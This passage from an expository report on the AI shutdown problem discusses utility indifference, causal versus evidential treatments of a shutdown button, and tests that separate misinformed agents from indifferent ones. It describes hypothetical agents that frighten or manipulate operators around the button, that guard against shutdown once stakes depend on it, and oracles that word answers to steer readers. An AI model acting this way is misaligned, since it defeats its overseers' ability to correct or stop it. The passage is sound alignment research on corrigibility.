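An agent with no adjustment might also press its button when it saw an asteroid coming. If asteroids didn't affect its shutdown goal, it would press the button to switch to that goal, so that the impact would no longer matter to it. The agent with fixed weights can't gain anything by switching, and it presses the button because it chooses as if doing so could move the asteroid.

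Soares and colleagues compare this behavior to *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what an agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The parallel isn't exact, because the agent with the mechanical arm may understand what its actions cause. Its mistake is to treat the button's position as evidence even though it arranged for the button to go down after bad luck.

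### Replacing conditioning with intervention

If conditioning is the problem, it could be replaced, and Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help. The Arbital entry describes how the researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor developed this idea.

It first considers a simpler rule, in which the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed, but at the correct figure. The agent looks for an action that is best given some probability of a press and that really produces that probability. In the asteroid example, there may be no such action. Suppose both of the agent's goals count an impact as bad, and the agent starts by assuming a 10% chance of a press. It decides to press the button if the asteroid hits, and acts as if this cut the chance of an impact to 10%. But the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting, so the chance of a press is now 99%. Given that figure, the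 agent would do better to press the button if the asteroid *misses*, which makes an impact seem only 1% likely. The real chance of a press then falls to 1%, and the first plan looks better again.

Olah and Taylor's proposal avoids this loop by using do() for both cases. This operator, from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, cuts every link from earlier events to the button in the agent's model, then sets the button up or down. The links it cuts include an arm that responds to the coin or a commitment that responds to the asteroid. The agent sees no benefit in making its bad luck coincide with a press, because the button no longer depends on its luck in either case it considers.

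The AI's makers could get a similar result by conditioning on an event that has no relevant causes. Armstrong suggested using a chaotic random event that the AI cannot influence, in a post on counterfactuals summarised in *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015). The outcome of such an event gives no evidence about what came before, so conditioning on it is equivalent to setting it from outside. The random device on the wire in his original method serves the same purpose.

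In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor then explained what was wrong with the repair. Taylor's example uses a die with three results. With a very small probability ε, an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability, a second invisible mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise, the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button goes down, but not how the die landed. It cares about its normal goal only if the first mechanism acts, and about its shutdown goal only if the second does. Armstrong's pair of rare quantum events, one pressing the button and one blocking it, works in much the same way.

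This agent has no reason to touch the button, because force has no effect on the button in the only cases the agent cares about. If its makers weight the two goals equally, it pursues the average of the two until the moment a press is possible. It gathers resources and puts off important decisions, since it will soon learn which goal to follow. If the makers put almost all the weight on the normal goal, the result is a form of utility indifference.

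The first problem Taylor raises is that the agent will take bad bets. In the cases it cares about, whether the button goes down is unrelated to whether anyone pushes it. With equal weights, the agent would act as if the button had an even chance of staying up while someone was pushing it, when the real chance is ε.

The second problem, which Taylor credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more troubling. Suppose there is an even chance that the operators will try to press the button, and that they would use explosives if the button stuck. The agent's plan is worth 10 if they don't try to shut it down and 0 if they blow it up. The agent could manipulate them beforehand so that they would never use the explosives, but this would reduce the plan's value by 1. In reality the button works, so the operators don't use the explosives. But an agent that imagines something holding the button up expects an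 explosion half the time, so it values doing nothing at 5 and manipulating the operators at 9.

An agent that conditions on no press would not choose manipulation. If the button is still up, almost certainly nobody tried to press it, so doing nothing is worth nearly 10 and manipulation only 9. The two ways of disbelieving in a press fail in opposite situations. Conditioning gives the agent a reason to alarm its operators so that they press the button. Intervention removes this reason, but it makes the agent worry about what the operators will do when the button fails for no apparent reason.

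The operators could promise not to use explosives if the button ever stuck, but Taylor considers this fragile and unrealistic. They would be giving up a second safeguard because of a peculiarity in the first. Armstrong's own method has the same weakness, because an agent that plans as though a button press had no effect on it must plan for operators who have just seen the button fail.

Both of Taylor's problems arise because the agent ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen. The Arbital entry raises the suspicion that an agent that cannot account for the real connection between the button and other events may give the actual world a probability of zero or close to it. With equal weights and an even chance that someone pushes the button, half of the weight would go to cases where the button stays up despite being pushed or goes down without being pushed. Taylor would prefer a method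 that didn't need an imagined intervention, but was unsure whether one exists.

Benja Fallenstein, one of Armstrong's co-authors on *Corrigibility*, reached a similar verdict on Armstrong's original method. According to *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas*, Fallenstein accepted that the 2015 paper did not represent the method exactly, and that the method avoids the problem the paper describes. But he said the method could still be interpreted as shifting the agent's probabilities, and would still make the agent do stupid things. The worked examples support both points. Armstrong's agent has no reason to frighten its operators after a failed project, but it has a reason to manipulate operators who might respond to a stuck button.

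### The claim of 2025 and the payment argument

Yudkowsky and Soares, who also worked on the 2015 paper, present the shutdown problem as an imaginary conversation in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A programmer proposes writing code that switches the AI's utility function when someone presses the button. A more experienced computer scientist proposes combining the two functions into one, then scaling them so that each offers the same expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why each proposal fails.

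They answer that this idea is "isomorphic" to the AI believing that nobody can ever press the button, a mathematical term for structures that match exactly in every respect that counts. They add that such an AI has a reason to terrify the user into pressing the button whenever it suffers a setback. Setbacks then coincide with presses, so an AI with an "injured belief system" concludes that the setbacks cannot happen.

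This accurately describes the 2015 function. The proof in *Corrigibility* shows that the agent's choices before the button is pressed exactly match those the false belief would produce, and the agent with the failed project behaves just as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But only the choices match, since the agent's actual probabilities are unaffected. The match also ends when the button is pressed, because the agent then notices the press and shuts down.

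The argument also needs more than the belief that a press is impossible. An agent could act on that belief by imagining that an outside force holds up the button, and it would then gain nothing by terrifying anyone. It has a motive to terrify people only if it treats the absence of a press as evidence that things have gone well. The supplement's wording does not distinguish these two cases, but its description of setbacks makes clear that the authors mean the second case, conditioning.

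They also limit the claim in a footnote, where they write that they have seen this failure in "some clever ideas". *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints the passage, shows that the footnote belongs to the sentence about the injured beliefs. The claim's scope matters because, according to the post, an earlier draft of the supplement gave the intuitions gained from this research as the real reason for the authors' strong confidence that the problem is hard.

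One reader thought that a payment fixed when the button is pressed would avoid the difficulty, and gave the example of two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device estimates how long each journey would take from where he is. It then adjusts his reward so that he can expect the same amount as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

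Suppose that at ten o'clock Bob can expect £100 if he carries on to the bridge, and £90 plus the extra £10 if Alice sends him to the cathedral. Suppose also that on half of all evenings a closed road leaves him 40 minutes from the bridge, so he can expect only £80. If Alice presses the button on those evenings, the device calculates his payment from his new position and brings his expected reward to £80. He averages £90 whatever Alice does, so he has no reason to frighten her into pressing the button when the road is closed.

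The 2015 function would pay him differently. If Alice pressed the button every time the road was closed, the road would be clear on every evening without a press, and those evenings would average £100. The function would use that average to set his reward for the evenings with a press, so he would expect £100 every evening. He would give up almost £10 an evening to make sure that Alice pressed the button whenever the road was closed.

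The payment works because it accounts for the setback before compensating Bob for the press. The reader acknowledged that this is very close to Armstrong's method. It makes Bob choose as if he believed a press would change nothing. That belief is also false, but it does not reward him for managing the news. So the 2025 claim does not cover every way of compensating an agent for a press.

The scheme still depends on what information the device has. If Bob hears about a closed road and the device has no record of it, the device will offer him £100 for a journey that he knows is worth £80, and he will want Alice to press the button. Bostrom's objection about the backup copy involved the same kind of gap in information. The reader suggested that someone who knew everything that had happened could calculate the reward afterwards, or that the makers could write every case into Bob's utility function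 from the start.

Such a calculation would also need an assumption about what Alice would have done if Bob had ignored her signal. If it counts only the minutes he would have spent walking, her reaction does not matter to him. If it includes the chance that she would have chased him, he has a reason to pacify her in advance, just as Taylor's agent has a reason to manipulate its operators.

The reader believed that the payment fully solved the narrow problem of switching an AI between two goals without giving it a reason to control the switch, and wondered why the book still described the problem as open. Part of the answer is that *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* also requires the AI to install the same button in any robots it builds. Bob will not spend even a second preparing for a press, so the payment gives him no reason to install those buttons.

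## Whether bets and choices can show what the agent believes

Bob knows that Alice may press her button, but he plans his evening as though a press would change nothing. Someone who watched him without knowing how he was paid might conclude that he had never heard of the button. A commenter on *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn’t exist* argued that there is no difference to find between false beliefs and changed preferences, citing the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. An outcome can count for little in that calculation because it is unlikely or because little is at stake, and an observer can't tell which from the agent's choices.

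The reader had considered whether a false belief might distort other beliefs and produce contradictions, but thought an agent would be fine if it started with a probability of zero and reasoned correctly from there. The reader also expected both agents to react alike to proof that a shutdown had succeeded. That is wrong about Armstrong's 2010 agent, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. The reply was only that indifference doesn't work that way, with a reference to the 2010 report.

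The argument deserves a fuller answer, because economists have known for decades that it is largely right about bets.

### Exchanging probability for utility

Suppose the warehouse agent can stack its crates indoors or in the yard, where rain would ruin most of them. It always chooses the yard. Two engineers explain this choice differently. Anna thinks the agent believes there is a 50% chance of rain. Ben thinks it believes rain is unlikely but cares far more about crates on wet days than on dry ones.

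| | Anna's account | Ben's account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dry day | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a wet day | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of stacking indoors, if dry / if wet | 40 / 40 | 25 / 100 |
| Utility of stacking in the yard, if dry / if wet | 80 / 10 | 50 / 25 |
| Expected utility of stacking indoors | 40 | 40 |
| Expected utility of stacking in the yard | 45 | 45 |

Compared with Anna, Ben has multiplied the probability of a dry day by 1.6 and divided the utilities of dry days by 1.6. He has done the same for wet days with a factor of 0.4. These factors cancel in the expected utility of every option, so even a complete record of what the agent would choose could not settle the disagreement.

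Tsakas (2025) states in *Belief identification by proxy* that any beliefs that give every state of the world a nonzero probability can explain an agent's choices as well as its actual beliefs do. For this to work, the utilities in each state must be multiplied by the state's probability under the actual beliefs and divided by its probability under the substitute beliefs.

Armstrong used this exchange to build agents, but it also limits what anyone can infer from watching them. One reader of *Utility vs Probability* recalled a statistics textbook teaching that probabilities and costs form a single whole, which people can divide only arbitrarily. Another warned that people sure that there is one right thing to want could describe anyone with other values as wanting it too but having false beliefs, and could then demand that they correct their "errors".

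Someone replied that such a translation is not easy, because turning an agent that maximises a complicated utility function into one that minimises it would mean redefining the whole universe. The arithmetic supports this, because probabilities are never negative. Rescaling them can make a state matter more or less to an agent, but it cannot make the agent seek what it used to avoid.

### What Savage assumed

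In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known method of inferring people's beliefs from their choices. If people would rather receive a prize if one event happens than if another does, Savage infers that they think the first event is more likely. This works only if the prize is worth the same to them whichever event happens.

Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines that assumption through a case that the mathematician Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli makes Mr Smith a surgeon, so that his opinion of her chances is worth having, and sends a decision theorist to discover it by offering him bets. Money is worth its face value to him if she lives. Baccelli then considers four ways in which her death might change what it is worth:

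- *The cautious husband* would value a sum of money at its square root.
- *The ascetic husband* would rather have less money than more.
- *The downhearted husband* would get half as much out of every sum.
- *The devastated husband* would not care how much he had.

The cautious husband's bets are inconsistent, so a decision theorist can at least tell that something is wrong. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving. He can bet on her death, or on an event with probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is 5. With a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death, since 0.5 × √9 is 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 is 0.9. The ascetic husband's bets are even stranger, because they suggest that he considers an impossible event more likely than her death.

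Savage's conditions exclude both of these husbands, but the downhearted husband satisfies them. His bets are consistent, but they suggest that he thinks his wife is twice as likely to live as to die, when he really thinks the two are equally likely. The conditions guarantee that the decision theorist can explain his choices with a utility function that is the same whether she lives or dies, but not that this is his actual utility function. Baccelli calls this the least known part of the problem, though Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane had discussed it in 1990.

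Savage himself answered by redescribing the prizes, so that Mr Smith would win "$50 and the operation has failed" instead of just "$50". Baccelli objects that Mr Smith would then have to rank impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but added, in a letter that Tsakas quotes, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

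### Two kinds of null event

The case of the devastated husband is the most relevant to shutdown. He believes that his wife has a 50% chance of dying, but he will accept any bet that he would lose only if she died, however large the loss. His choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so by Savage's method we would conclude that he thinks her death is impossible.

Her death is a *null event* for him, which means that what happens if she dies makes no difference to any of his choices. Savage gives every null event a probability of zero. Baccelli points out that an event can be null in two ways. It is *cognitively null* if the agent thinks it cannot happen, and *conatively null* if the agent doesn't care what happens once it has.

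The misinformed agent and the indifferent agent illustrate the two. A successful shutdown is cognitively null for the misinformed agent. It is conatively null for the agent in Armstrong's 2017 paper that receives the same fixed reward whenever the event happens. That agent is the devastated husband in another setting, down to the constant utility. (Rescaling an event's utilities makes the event null only if the factor is zero, which removes every difference between the outcomes, as the fixed reward does. A positive factor only shrinks or stretches those differences.)

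According to Baccelli, an observer who sees only an agent's choices can safely conclude only that the agent gives some probability to any event that is *not* null for it. So if engineers see an agent turn down a bet because of what it would lose in a shutdown, they know it thinks a shutdown is possible. They learn much less if it accepts the bet.

### A bet on shutdown

Suppose someone has pressed the warehouse agent's button, and the device on the wire will let the signal through with probability 0.99. A visitor offers the agent a bet. If the device blocks the signal, the agent gains one crate. If the signal gets through, the visitor burns 1,000 crates that are already in the loading bay. (The calculations for this bet and for the scoring rule below are this report's own.)

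| Agent | Effect of the bet if the signal is blocked | Effect if it gets through | Probability it gives to a shutdown | Expected gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | +1 | −1,000 | 0.99 | −989.99 |
| Misinformed | +1 | −1,000 | 0 | +1 |
| Indifferent, 2010 method | +1 | +1 | 0.99 | +1 |
| Indifferent, fixed reward | +1 | 0 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

Only the unmodified agent declines. The other three would accept even if the visitor threatened to burn a million crates, so we can't tell from their answers whether they expect to be shut down.

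The 2010 agent knows that it will almost certainly lose the crates, which lowers the original utility of a shutdown by 1,000. But its compensation term raises the utility of a shutdown to match that of carrying on, which is now worth one crate more. The term therefore rises by 1,001, and the agent values losing the bet exactly as much as winning it.

This depends on the agent recalculating the compensation term for the history in which it accepted the bet. Tsakas notes that adding a constant to all the utilities in one state does not change the beliefs that an observer infers from bets. If the engineers had calculated the term once and fixed it at 100, the loss of 1,000 crates would have counted in full, the agent would have declined the bet, and its bets would have been a good guide to its beliefs.

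Such an agent would not stay indifferent, however. Once 1,000 crates depended on the device, it would have a strong reason to stop the signal, just as the agent in *Corrigibility* had a reason to protect itself after it won the lottery. The recalculation that stops the agent from guarding its button also stops its bets from revealing its beliefs. Engineers cannot keep one effect without the other, because a bet on shutdown reveals a belief only if the agent minds losing the bet, and an agent that minds losing has a reason to interfere.

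### Paying for an honest forecast

Instead of offering one bet, the engineers could ask the agent how likely a shutdown is to succeed and reward it for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* scores a forecast against what happens, so that forecasters expect to score highest by stating the probability they believe. The quadratic rule, for example, gives a score of 1 minus the square of the forecaster's error. If the agent says 0.99 and the shutdown succeeds, its error is 0.01 and it scores 0.9999. If the shutdown fails, its error is 0.99 and it scores 0.0199.

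| Stated probability of shutdown | Expected payment to the unmodified agent | Value to the indifferent agent (2010 method) | Value to the misinformed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |

The unmodified agent does best by reporting what it believes. The misinformed agent also reports its actual belief, which is zero. The indifferent agent believes the probability is 0.99, but it too does best by answering zero, because a payment after a successful shutdown is worth nothing extra to it. The fixed-reward agent would give the same answer, since it counts only payments received when the signal is blocked.

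A different proper scoring rule or larger payments would not help. Every proper scoring rule rewards honesty, so someone who is certain that the shutdown will fail does best by answering zero. The indifferent agent also answers zero, because it compares answers only by what they would earn if the shutdown failed.

Asking about an identical device in another warehouse wouldn't help the engineers either, even if its results were independent of those of the agent's own device. Neither modification affects what the agents believe about that device. The misinformed agent is wrong only about its own, so both agents would honestly say that the device in the other warehouse lets signals through 99 times in 100.

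Human forecasters can mislead people in a similar way. Tsakas mentions small investors who copy the forecasts of large ones without knowing what the large ones already own. A fund that stands to gain from a fall in prices may bet on a rise to protect itself, so its bets can misrepresent what it expects. Baccelli's example is closer to the indifferent agent. An expert on a foreign election is sure that one candidate will win, and thinks this would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter afterwards. Anyone who tried to infer the expert's opinion from bets would be badly misled, although the expert might state it if asked.

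### Other ways to recover the belief

Economists have looked for ways to identify beliefs without assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Tsakas proposes adding a second uncertain fact, or *proxy*, that the person has no stake in once the main question is settled. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She would enjoy money more if he did, so her bets on his recovery are an unreliable guide to how likely she thinks it is. The husband joins a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so her bets on which it was reliably show what she believes about it.

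Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 3/4 if he recovered and at 1/3 if he did not. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to the known chance of one half, so she must give recovery a probability of 0.4. She would put the chance that he had the placebo at 1/4 if he recovered, so she gives a probability of 0.1 to his having the placebo and recovering. Half of all patients get the placebo, so she thinks he would recover without the drug one time in five. This is the belief Tsakas wants, and finding it did not require her to bet on his recovery.

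The method would work for the downhearted husband, who still gets some value from money after his wife's death, but it fails for the indifferent agent. The engineers might toss a coin to decide which of two devices to fit to the wire, then offer the agent bets on which one it was. To learn what the agent would think if it had been shut down, they would need bets that pay only after a shutdown, and the agent doesn't care about those. Tsakas also assumes that people give every state a nonzero probability, which the misinformed agent doesn't do.

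Another approach, which the economist Jacques Drèze began in 1961, infers people's beliefs from their efforts to influence events. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) disputes the common view that the problem can be solved only where people can influence events. Drèze's approach would be little use here, because neither modified agent will give up anything to make its shutdown more or less likely. The engineers would see no efforts from which to infer a belief.

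The approach of the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, which Baccelli favoured in 2017, comes closer to succeeding. In it, people rank outcomes whose probabilities are given, such as a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of "$50 and the operation has failed". Their own opinion about whether the operation will fail doesn't affect their answers, so an observer can use the answers to work out how much they value money if it fails and if it succeeds. The observer can then adjust for this when interpreting their ordinary choices, and so infer their beliefs.

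This method can tell the devastated husband apart from a husband who thinks his wife's death is impossible. If both are told to suppose that she has died, the devastated husband would not care whether he gets $50 or nothing, while the other would still rather have the $50. The method cannot discover how likely the devastated husband thinks her death is.

To apply the method to the shutdown bet, we ask both agents to suppose that the signal has a 99 per cent chance of getting through. The misinformed agent still has its original utility function, so under this supposition it values the bet at −989.99 and declines. The indifferent agent still accepts, so the two agents choose differently in the hypothetical bet even though they made the same choice in the real one.

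Baccelli acknowledges that it isn't clear what it means to have such a preference. Mr Smith would have to say what he would choose if he had beliefs that he doesn't have, and no one can watch him make that choice. Baccelli still argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in some way like this. But an AI agent is a computer program, so if its engineers can find where it stores its probabilities, they can copy the agent, write 0.99 into the copy, offer it the bet and watch what it chooses.

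### Two views of belief

Whether the commenter was right depends partly on what a belief is. On one view, an agent's beliefs are whatever best explains its choices. Thornley adopts a cautious version of this view when he discusses the shutdown problem. Readers who dislike saying that a machine "knows" something can take him to mean that it "acts like it knows", and his theorems assume only that people can model the agent as if it had beliefs. According to Tsakas, much mathematical work on the foundations of decision theory also treats belief as part of a model, without much concern for whether the agent really has it.

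This view suits the shutdown problem in one respect, because the operators need the machine to behave in a certain way. The commenter's case is also strongest on this view, because under it, if the two accounts of an agent explain all its choices equally well, there is no further fact about which is true.

The indifferent agent's choices fit a false belief that its shutdown will fail, but they also fit a true belief combined with unusual values, so the choices alone do not show which it has. To conclude that the agent's belief is false, a critic must also assume, as Savage does, that outcomes are worth the same to the agent with and without a shutdown. The engineers made that assumption false when they changed the utility function.

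A critic could reply that the false belief is the simpler explanation, because it needs only one probability of zero, while Armstrong's method needs a compensation term for every history. Baccelli is not persuaded by a similar defence of Savage's assumption that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world. He thinks simplicity is a good reason to keep a slightly inaccurate assumption that a theory badly needs. But economists drop Savage's assumption without difficulty when they study insurance, where they commonly assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. The false-belief explanation also contradicts the record of how the agent was built, so its simplicity does not make it the best explanation.

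On the other view, a belief is an internal state that guides inference and reports as well as choices. Baccelli and Tsakas both treat beliefs as something a person has whether or not anyone can detect them. Economists often prefer bets to direct questions because they want to learn the beliefs a person is prepared to act on. Bets would mislead them about the indifferent agent, because it would bet as if it were safe from shutdown while using a shutdown probability of 0.99 for everything else.

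The post *Why can’t we use wrong probabilities in real life?* explains why that number matters. A start-up founder might find it more cheering to imagine a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion than a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion. The expected profit is the same, but a person with a limited model of the world cannot change one probability without disturbing others. The post adds that nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probability and utility than to get each right separately.

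The same is true in the warehouse. Suppose the dispatcher needs to order lorries and asks the agent how many crates to expect by evening, and the agent answers from its probabilities rather than for a reward. It would pack 100 crates if it kept running and none after a shutdown. The indifferent agent predicts an average of one crate, even though it plans a full day's packing. The misinformed agent predicts 100, so the dispatcher orders lorries that aren't needed. On this view Armstrong is right that his agent has no false belief, and the difference matters to people who rely on what the agent tells them.

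One objection to this view is that it would be odd to call the agent's 0.99 a belief if the number sat in memory and never affected a forecast, inference or choice. The objection doesn't apply to Armstrong's 2010 agent, even before the signal arrives. In the warehouse with the unreliable mains, its accurate estimate of the power supply led it to use the conveyor, while the misinformed agent carried the crates by hand.

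The fixed-reward agent also carried them by hand, although it too had an accurate estimate. For that design, the commenter's argument holds for every choice the agent makes before the event, so engineers will need evidence other than its choices to learn what it believes.

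## Tests that tell a misinformed agent from an indifferent one

An agent's choices before a shutdown may show nothing about whether it expects one, but its reaction to news of the shutdown and its behavior afterwards can show much more. Suppose the engineers fit the warehouse agent's detonator with a charge small enough to leave part of the agent running. Someone has pressed the button, and the device on the wire lets the signal through 99 times in 100. A sensor then reports that the detonator fired.

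### News that the detonator fired

The sensor gives a wrong reading once in 1,000. Before the report, the indifferent agent thought the odds of a firing were 99 to 1. The report is 999 times as likely after a firing as without one, so the odds rise to 98,901 to 1, a probability of about 99.999%. The misinformed agent started with odds of zero, which are still zero after multiplying by 999, so it has to conclude that the sensor is wrong.

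The misinformed agent's error may affect how it treats the sensor's other readings. Suppose both agents initially thought there was a 1% chance that the sensor had failed and was giving random readings. The indifferent agent got the report it expected from a working sensor, so it lowers that chance to about 0.5%. The misinformed agent can explain the report only by a failed sensor or a rare error from a working one, so it raises the chance of failure to about 83%. If the sensor also detects smoke, the misinformed agent will pay little attention to a fire warning.

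More evidence makes the problem worse. If four separate sensors of this kind all report a firing, the misinformed agent puts the chance that all four are wrong by accident at roughly one in 780 million. If it initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that somebody had rigged them all, it is now 99.9% sure that somebody has.

Rewarding accurate forecasts fails as a test before the event, but it now works too. The compensation term depends only on what happened before the device gave its result, so later rewards count in full. Unless it has already committed to an answer, the indifferent agent now does best by saying 99.999%, while the misinformed agent still says zero.

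### What the agents do afterwards

Suppose the blast has filled the north doorway with rubble. In an intact building, the agent could send 60 crates through the north door, but now it can send none. It can send 20 through the south door in either case. The compensation term is therefore 60 − 20, or 40. After the sensor's report, the agents value the two doors as follows, with the fixed reward set at 0:

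| Agent | North door | South door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 60 | 20 | North |
| Indifferent, 2010 method | 40 | 60 | South |
| Indifferent, fixed reward | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | North |

The misinformed agent plans as if the building still existed. The 2010 agent adds 40 to the value of both doors in the worlds where the detonator fired, so the south door is still worth 20 more than the other.

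The fixed-reward agent knows as much about the rubble as the 2010 agent does, but its utility is the same in every world with a firing, so in those worlds it has no reason to prefer either door. It therefore chooses based on the one in about 99,000 chance that the sensor was wrong, and sends its crates to a door that it is almost certain they can't get through. With a flat utility, an indifferent agent acts the same way as a misinformed one, even though their beliefs still differ.

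Armstrong's 2017 paper gives an example in which a flat utility does what the makers want. A robot at a concert venue gives wristbands to people it takes for adults, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. It judges age correctly from looks two times in three. A human checks the ID of one customer in 100, corrects any mistake with the wristband and takes a point from the robot. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per customer, while judging by looks earns about 0.5.

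Armstrong's remedy is to count the robot's reward only for customers whose ID a human checks. For those customers, giving everyone a wristband earns nothing on average, while judging by looks earns a sixth of a point. The robot therefore judges by looks, although it knows that checks are rare. In Armstrong's model, the robot can never be sure that a customer went unchecked. If it learned that the checker had gone home, it would have no reason to refuse a child a drink.

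An agent's behavior after the shutdown signal matters because shutting down can take time. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the signal arrives when it has started constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has built, parts of the agent may need to keep running for days. An agent that cannot believe it is being shut down will have trouble carrying out whichever kind of shutdown its makers prefer.

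### A flat utility that copes with the event

In 2015 Armstrong described a way to combine a flat utility with sensible conduct after the event. He imagined a signal travelling along a wire through a noisy gas. At the far end, a second AI starts up if it receives a particular 100-bit code and erases itself if it receives anything else. The makers send the correct code, but there is a minute chance that the gas will replace the signal with random digits. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle.

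The first AI's utility is the same in every world without a miracle, so it plans only for worlds where the miracle happens. In those worlds, the random digits match the code, which has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰. The AI therefore prepares for the second AI to stay off, although it knows that the second AI will almost certainly start.

When the code arrives, the first AI isn't surprised. Among the worlds still possible, it cares only about those in which the gas replaced the code with an identical one. The second AI is running in those worlds too, so the first AI drops its earlier plans and adapts. If the makers had instead made the first AI's utility constant across all worlds in which the code arrives, the first AI would have kept preparing for the second AI to be off.

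A false belief in the miracle would have the same effect only if the AI were certain of it. An AI that thought a miracle very likely would change its mind when the code arrived, because the code is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to arrive without a miracle. An AI that was certain of a miracle would adapt just as Armstrong's does. So engineers who see an agent cope well after an event can't conclude that its beliefs are true unless they know which event its makers told it to disregard.

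### A second detonator

The engineers could also attach an identical device and detonator to an old safe, press the button and ask the agent, without offering a reward, whether the signal will get through. Both agents give the same answer if the two devices work independently. But the misinformed agent's false belief about the first device can change its answer about the second if it is unsure about something the devices have in common.

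Suppose the agent originally thinks there is a 90% chance that both devices came from a good batch, which lets 99 signals in 100 through. Otherwise they came from a bad batch, which lets one in 100 through. The indifferent agent puts the chance of the second signal getting through at 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 89%. To create the misinformed agent, the makers deleted every world in which its own device lets the signal through. The bad batch accounts for eleven-twelfths of the remaining probability, so this agent puts the chance at about 9%.

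A correct answer doesn't prove that all the agent's beliefs are true, since its makers may have kept a false belief from affecting the others. Such confinement is also a concern for anyone who implants beliefs in a language model. It is easy with Armstrong's quantum device, because the device's failure rate is known and a second device would provide no further information.

The engineers should also ask the agent for a forecast instead of watching what precautions it takes. The fixed-reward agent would forecast 89%, but it would act as if the chance were 9% when deciding whether to empty the safe first. Its reward counts only if its own device blocks the signal, which mostly happens with a bad batch.

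### Reading the probabilities directly

If the agent's design stores probabilities and utilities separately, the engineers can look them up. They need both, because in the earlier example with the explosives, the unmodified agent gives an explosion the same probability as the indifferent agent and gives destruction the same utility as the misinformed agent.

One reader objected in 2010 that an AI's utility function would probably emerge from a huge number of internal calculations, which nobody could adjust or inspect, rather than being a separate piece of code. The reader added that if people could read the function, they could simply check whether it favoured the outcomes they wanted. Armstrong replied that knowing a utility function is very different from knowing what it will lead to.

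His reply answers the second point but not the first. If the engineers can't find the utility function, they can't check the compensation term, and they could hardly have installed it. In his report, Armstrong therefore hopes for an adjustment that is in one place and easy to verify, because an AI would find it hard to alter without its makers noticing.

### The oracle and the impossible event

One of Armstrong's reasons for changing an AI's utilities instead of its beliefs applies when the AI survives the event. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. If it cares about what happens after people read its answers, it may word them to manipulate the readers. In 2010 Armstrong suggested passing each answer through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it, and making the oracle indifferent to whether the answer is erased. The oracle would then choose its answers as if nobody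 would read them.

The makers could instead make the oracle certain that the process will erase every answer. But people read nearly all of its answers, so the oracle would keep learning that something it believed impossible had happened. Armstrong thought that learning of such an event was probably unhealthy for an AI. An AI with a false belief about its detonator, by contrast, might be destroyed before it could discover the error. An indifferent oracle expects people to read its answers and isn't surprised when they do.

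*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) developed the idea into a full design. If the process erases an answer, an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before people read the answer. The oracle therefore reports what it would expect to happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world the oracle uses for planning.

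This design depends on what people do after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, the answer is useful only if they would test the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise the automatic system has no result to score the answer against. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would predict this and describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

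Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read a forecast, they helped to fulfil it, and the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for those that people read.

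An oracle of this design can know that the profit will be 7.8 and still answer 6, so the published 6 does not show that it was mistaken about the effect of its own forecast. Engineers who want to know what it expects have to look inside it. In this experiment, they would not have found a more accurate expectation there. Indifference leaves accurate beliefs intact, but the agent must acquire them some other way, and this network received no feedback on published forecasts from which it could have learned that publication raised profits.

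### A module that uses the AI's forecasts

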